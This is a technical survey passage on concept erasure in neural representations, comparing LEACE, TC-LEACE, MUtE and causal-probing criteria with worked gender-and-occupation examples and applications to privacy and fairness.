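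The criterion for TC-LEACE was also rather lenient. The plan allowed its conditional AUROC to be up to 0.0785 higher than LEACE's, a margin based on the noise in the attack. For RAD-DINO, the 95% interval for the difference was only −0.021 to 0.014, which is better evidence than passing the test. For the other two models, the selected attackers did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, by 0.025 and 0.023.

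These results cover one pair of attributes at one hospital. The researchers had also explored the same images before settling on their plan, so the results need confirmation on new data.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

In a broader test, He and colleagues used the celebrity photographs in CelebA. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, and 85 had enough images in every combination. The association |β| ranged from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. They kept 80% of the people in the dataset out of all exploratory work and used four general-purpose image models.

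After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label still predicted the erased attribute with an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model. At least 91% of the original conditional leakage remained. Most of it was nonlinear, since logistic regression reached an AUROC of only 0.579 for CLIP.

Using only statistics from before the erasure, the formula for the lost accuracy predicted the linear classifiers' loss on comparisons across groups with an average error of about 0.003. It explained 92% to 96% of the variation in that loss between pairs, while the strength of the association alone explained about half. The formula greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks, which global guardedness does not constrain.

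The researchers had predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss on average over all 85 pairs, but the result did not meet their planned significance limit of 0.05. The average loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, with p-values of 0.014–0.039 that rose to 0.056–0.109 after correction for twelve tests. The calculation also had a flaw that the researchers had not anticipated in their plan, because only 356 of the 1,000 resamples of the data met its rule for group sizes.

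The average combines very different results for strong and weak associations. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it was very slightly worse than LEACE. This fits the theory, because TC-LEACE can delete two directions where LEACE deletes one, and without an association there is no shared signal to preserve.

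## Removing a label and removing a concept

Global and within-group erasers both make a recorded label harder to predict. But finding out whether a model relies on gender requires a representation that would have been the same if the person's gender, and nothing else about them, had been different.

### A definition by intervention

Kumar and colleagues call a feature of a representation concept-causal if it changes when the concept is changed and the input is changed to match. Removal succeeds if it eliminates every concept-causal feature and leaves the others undamaged. In practice, they would tolerate a little of the concept remaining, but not the loss of correlated task features.

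To put this in symbols, let the representation be f(g, u), where g is gender and u is everything else about the input, including occupation. An eraser r removes the concept if, for every u,

r(f(woman, u)) = r(f(man, u))

The share of women among nurses affects whether a label is predictable, but it can't affect whether an eraser meets this condition, because the condition doesn't include that share.

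In the worked example with noise, an eraser that deletes only the gender coordinate meets the condition exactly. But the occupation coordinate still predicts gender. Its sign gives the right occupation 97.7% of the time, and occupation agrees with gender 80% of the time, so the sign gives the right gender with probability

0.977 × 0.8 + 0.023 × 0.2 = 0.786

A correct concept eraser therefore fails a label test. LEACE passes the linear version of that test but fails the intervention condition, because it leaves o − 0.6g plus noise, which falls by 1.2 when gender changes from man to woman and occupation stays the same.

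| Result in the worked example | Deleting the gender coordinate | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Change when only gender changes | 0 | 1.2 |
| Gender accuracy of a fitted linear probe | 78.6% | 50% |
| Occupation accuracy | 97.7% | 80.2% |
| Share labeled as nurses, women minus men | 57 points | 21 points |
| TPR gap for nurses, women minus men | 0 points | −24 points |

Full statistical independence doesn't guarantee that a concept has been removed either. The XOR bit from the previous section is independent of gender, but it flips whenever gender changes and occupation stays the same.

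When gender and occupation are associated, the two aims conflict. A representation that meets the intervention condition depends only on u. If it still reveals whether someone is a nurse or a surgeon, it also helps predict their gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* avoids this conflict by assuming that u is independent of the concept, and states that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible without this assumption.

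TC-LEACE meets the intervention condition in the worked example, but it might not in real data. For instance, if female and male nurses work in different specialties, making their average representations equal would also remove some information about specialty.

The same difficulty affects tests on *Bias in Bios*. Pont and Garth trained separate gender probes for each occupation and found that most erasers left a lot of gender information within occupations, even when little remained across the whole dataset. This suggests the concept is still present, but the probes could also be using other differences between women and men in the same occupation.

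### Pairs that differ in one concept

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) specifies each concept by counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen".

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language (English or French) are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

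Park and colleagues note that separable concepts can still be correlated in ordinary text. Gender and occupation are separable because female surgeons exist, even though most surgeons are men. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) instead requires that intervening on one concept not affect the distribution of the other. If being a woman makes someone less likely to become a surgeon, gender and occupation are not separable under this condition.

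Counterfactual pairs give a direction for a concept because of how a language model chooses its next word. It represents the context by a vector λ and each word by a vector γ, and the probability of a word is proportional to the exponential of λ·γ. Dividing the probabilities of two words gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ_queen − γ_king)

The difference between the word vectors for "queen" and "king" is the direction that determines the choice between those two words. If other pairs, such as "woman" and "man", differ in the same direction, this direction measures gender for all of them. Park and colleagues point out that a trained probe could mix in a correlated concept, for instance if the French texts in its training data were disproportionately about men. The direction computed from word pairs avoids this problem because it is calculated without a sample of texts.

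Changing the gender a context implies requires a direction for context vectors instead of word vectors. Pairs of prompts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" could provide this direction, but pairs that differ in only one concept are hard to find. Park and colleagues therefore multiply the word direction by the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors. They assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, with each word counted once regardless of how common it is.

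They tested this on the Llama 2 7B model. Adding the gender direction to contexts such as "Long live the" made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but didn't change the odds of "King" against "king". They also found that the word pairs for each concept shared a common direction in 26 of the 27 concepts they tested. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

### Fitting an eraser to pairs

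Pairs can also supply the direction that an eraser deletes. Suppose a dataset contains every biography twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's. Half of the nurses are then women, and so are half of the surgeons, so the between part of C is zero. What remains is

C = ¼ × the average difference between the two versions

In the worked example, the two versions differ by (2, 0), so LEACE fitted to the pairs would delete only the gender coordinate, as it would in a balanced sample. A method designed for labels can therefore remove a concept if the concept varies independently of everything else in the data.

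The guarantee covers only the average difference. If changing gender moves the representations of nurses one way and those of surgeons the opposite way, the average can be zero, and LEACE then deletes nothing. Deleting the main directions of the individual differences, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word pairs, avoids this cancellation.

Gonen and Goldberg criticized that method because they found word clusters after the projection. These clusters show that a label is still predictable, but not that the concept remains. "Nurse" may be close to "receptionist" because of a gender stereotype or because the jobs are similar. We can't use word pairs to determine which, since "nurse" has no counterpart that differs only in gender.

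### When a pair direction contains occupation

A pair direction can have an occupation component even if both versions of a biography describe the same job, because a network may use pronouns to guess an occupation that the text leaves unclear. If the occupation coordinate in the worked example were o + 0.2g plus noise, the two versions would differ by (2, 0.4).

Deleting this direction is still correct, because the occupation component is the network's response to gender. The deletion leaves o plus noise, with no g, and this remainder predicts occupation with 97.5% accuracy. Unlike the difference between class means, pairs can thus separate the part of an occupation signal that comes from gender from the part that comes from the rest of the text.

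This works only if the pairs are good. Swapping pronouns leaves other cues in place, such as mentions of a women's college or a husband, and an eraser fitted to the swaps won't necessarily remove them. Kumar and colleagues argue that for most sensitive concepts, nobody can know how to change the input correctly.

The words in a pair can also differ in more than the target concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they also name different chess pieces. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that one pair can correspond to several concepts, and that a concept such as truthfulness has no word pairs. Averaging over many pairs reduces accidental differences but keeps any unwanted difference that all the pairs share.

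*MUtE* constructs counterfactuals in the representations instead of the text. It learns one invertible map for women and another for men, both leading to the same distribution. Applying the women's map and then the inverse of the men's map turns a woman's representation into a man's, and both versions have the same erased representation. According to the paper, infinitely many maps make a label unpredictable, including one that sends every input to the same point. Choosing which inputs should share an erased representation narrows the options.

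However, matching the two distributions does not hold occupation fixed. In the worked example, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses. Ignoring noise, a map from the women's distribution to the men's must change at least 60% of all women from nurses to surgeons.

The paper's own test also shows unintended changes. The test converted counterfactual representations of 628 short biographies back into text and compared the results with versions in which a program had swapped the gendered words. The comparison used BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps on a scale from 0 to 100.

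| Source of the counterfactual representation | Gendered words changed correctly | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Text with swapped words | 98% | 79 |
| Moving along the difference between class means | 46% | 61 |
| MUtE | 85% | 33 |

MUtE changed gender much more reliably than moving along the mean difference did, but it also changed more of the other content. In one biography, when MUtE changed the man to a woman, it also changed a college's location from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. The first row shows that gender can be changed thoroughly without such large changes elsewhere.

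### Perpendicular directions are weak evidence

Park and colleagues found that the directions of causally separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under their measure of angles, but this does not establish that a gender direction built from pairs is free of occupation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work weakened this evidence. Random vectors in hundreds of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and whitening can make concept directions nearly perpendicular even when the concepts are not separable. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it should not.

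Lee and colleagues also note that the theory covers only a model's last layer, where a linear step produces the word probabilities. Many erasers, however, edit earlier layers. A more direct check is to move representations along the gender direction and see whether the predicted occupation changes. Park and colleagues ran a similar test with capital letters.

### Walk and goes

An ordinary measure of information can also penalize an eraser for deleting the right direction. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a language that has only two verbs. "Goes" makes up 70% of verb occurrences and "walk" the other 30%, while "go" and "walks" never occur. One coordinate of the representation encodes number (singular or plural) and the other encodes the verb.

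The correct eraser deletes the number coordinate. The remaining coordinate, which they call the complement of the concept subspace, still identifies the verb, and the verb determines the number. The complement therefore contains all the information there is about number:

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits

Removing all the remaining information would require deleting the verb coordinate too, which would leave nothing. Guerner and colleagues conclude that zero remaining information is the wrong test for a concept eraser.

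They change the distribution on which they measure information. They split every representation into a concept component and a complement, then combine the concept component of one context with the complement of another, chosen independently. In the example, this gives four verbs:

| Verb | Original share | Share after recombining |
|---|---|---|
| goes (singular) | 70% | 49% |
| go (plural) | 0% | 21% |
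| walks (singular) | 0% | 21% |
| walk (plural) | 30% | 9% |

Each verb is now singular 70% of the time, so the verb gives no information about number. The correct complement scores zero, as it should.

The same idea shows that LEACE's direction is tilted in the worked example. The direction mixes gender with occupation, so part of the gender coordinate lies in the complement. Recombining components makes that part independent of the deleted component, but it still affects the gender coordinate. The complement therefore keeps information about gender, even though LEACE has achieved linear guardedness.

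Guerner and colleagues measure information through the language model's own next-word probabilities, without training a probe. Their four criteria compare the information in each component with the total before the split. The table also gives LEACE's average scores, where 1 is ideal.

| Criterion | What it measures | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Share of concept information absent from the complement | 0.64 |
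| Encapsulation | Share of concept information present in the concept component | 0.50 |
| Containment | Share of other information absent from the concept component | 0.77 |
| Stability | Share of other information present in the complement | 0.83 |

"Other information" means information about the next word that remains once the concept's value is known. Erasure and encapsulation test whether the split separates the concept, while containment and stability test whether the rest of the representation survives. Deleting the whole representation would give a perfect score on erasure but zero on stability.

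The averages cover verb number in English, grammatical gender in French and four aspects of restaurant reviews, such as whether the reviewer liked the food. For verb number, LEACE scored 0.78 on erasure with GPT-2 and 0.76 with Llama 2, and almost no stability was lost. For the review aspects, erasure scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.84.

Guerner and colleagues say they can't tell why LEACE falls short. Correlated features may have tilted its direction, as in the worked example, or the model may encode the concept nonlinearly, so no single direction contains all of it. For the reviews, LEACE usually scored much better on recombined representations than on the originals. This suggests that correlated information remained in the complement, but LEACE had found the concept's direction more accurately than an ordinary test would indicate.

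The measure recombines components into vectors that the model never produces, so the model may respond to them unusually. Guerner and colleagues also found that optimizing the measure takes too much computation, so it can be used to evaluate erasers but not yet to produce them.

They also tested the direction by replacing the concept component instead of deleting it. To make a plural context singular, they kept its complement and added the concept component from singular contexts. With English verbs, both models then chose the form with the new number almost as reliably as they had originally chosen the correct form. The method failed for French gender, which they attribute partly to a weaker model.

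### Erasing to what value?

Erasing gender produces a representation of neither a woman nor a man, whereas replacing it produces a representation of one or the other. This difference matters when researchers use an eraser to estimate how much a concept affects a model's predictions.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for such estimates. They wrote equations describing how concepts influence one another, then had GPT-4o write texts from the resulting values. To create a counterfactual, they changed one concept, recalculated the concepts that depend on it, and generated the text again with the same writer profile and template. The three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, posts describing symptoms, and job applicants' personal statements.

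Toker and colleagues used LEACE only on the symptom posts, where they interpret erasure as the absence of a symptom. They argue that erasure is ill-defined for gender and occupation, because changing either attribute replaces one value with another, and no value means "absent".

Even for symptoms, LEACE doesn't quite make the data represent the absence of the symptom, because it moves the means of both groups to the overall mean. If 30% of patients reported dizziness, the dizzy patients' mean would move only 70% of the way towards the other patients' mean, which would itself move 30% of the way towards the dizzy patients' original mean.

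This may be one reason LEACE did poorly. When two concept changes had different effects on a prediction, it ranked them correctly only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The best method, which looked up similar texts with the other concept value, was right 75% of the time on the same dataset.

The objection applies to measuring effects more than to hiding information. A company that wants a classifier to ignore gender can give women and men the same representation, even if that representation doesn't correspond to any real person. To estimate the effect of changing a woman to a man, researchers need the man's representation, and Guerner and colleagues' replacement method is one way to approximate it. On restaurant reviews that people had rewritten, LEACE's error in the direction of the effect on BERT's star ratings fell from 0.77 to 0.58 when this method was used.

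### What stays fixed when gender changes

In one of the nurse interviews, changing the nurse from a man to a woman also moved her from psychiatric to intensive care, because the benchmark's equations make department depend on gender. This counterfactual measures the total effect of gender, including its effect on a person's career. The intervention condition holds the department fixed, so it measures only the direct effect.

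What an eraser should remove depends on whether the concept includes its effects on other attributes. A hiring classifier that ignores gender should treat a man and a woman equally if both are surgeons with the same experience, so the eraser has to preserve information about occupation and experience. If the aim is also to remove the effects of gender on people's careers, the eraser has to remove some information about occupation. Removing the concept is then closer to making the gender label unpredictable, and some of what would otherwise count as collateral removal becomes part of the target.

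Experts may disagree about this choice, and data alone can't settle it. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that swapping pronouns leaves out other changes in a person's life, but that warning applies to the total effect. Swapping pronouns approximates the direct effect better, though someone still has to decide whether a women's college or maternity leave counts as part of gender.

Pairs also take a lot of work to produce, and results depend on who makes them. Earlier research found that counterfactuals written by language models gave the best explanations when people had written the reference texts. On LIBERTy, these counterfactuals did much worse than looking up similar texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that people and language models both make the smallest possible edit, so scores on the earlier tests depended more on similar editing than on estimating the effect correctly. Their own references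 avoid this problem but rely on synthetic texts and simplified equations.

Labels require fewer assumptions than counterfactuals. Anyone with recorded labels can check whether a classifier predicts them for new people, without deciding what would have happened if those people had been different. But *MUtE* notes that dividing people into categories of gender, race or religion requires agreement that may be hard to reach across cultures and legal systems. Counterfactuals require the same agreement, plus a view about what each category affects.

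### When the label is the right target

For privacy, it usually doesn't matter how a representation reveals an attribute. He et al. consider an attacker, such as a hospital with its own patients' records, who knows which of some patients have a chest tube and trains a classifier to identify others who have one. The classifier may detect the tube itself or signs of a disease that often requires one. A concept eraser would remove only the evidence of the tube itself, so the attacker could still use the signs of disease.

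TC-LEACE's narrower target, the label among patients with the same diagnosis, still requires removing more than the concept of a tube. Patients with a large collapsed lung are more likely to need a tube, so the size of the collapse helps predict the tube even when the diagnosis is the same. An eraser used for privacy should remove that evidence too, but removing it would be collateral in a study of whether a model relies on the tube.

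A parity rule, such as one requiring a recruiter to select women and men at equal rates, is another reason to target the label. In the worked example, deleting only the gender coordinate leaves a 57-point difference in the shares labeled as nurses, because the women and men have different occupations. LEACE reduces the difference to 21 points, which still violates the rule, because giving both groups the same mean representation doesn't guarantee equal selection rates.

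If the rule instead requires equal treatment of people with the same occupation, LEACE is the worse choice in this example, because it creates a gap in true positive rates and deleting the gender coordinate does not.

Making a single classifier fairer may not require erasing anything. *MUtE* also trained classifiers on 50,000 biographies and counterfactual versions of them, without editing the original representations. The TPR gap fell from 0.171 to 0.099 and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.6%. Erasing gender with MUtE reduced the gap by a similar amount, from 0.164 to 0.091, but lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 70.2%. Training on pairs doesn't hide gender, so it doesn't help with privacy, and it has to be repeated for each new classifier.
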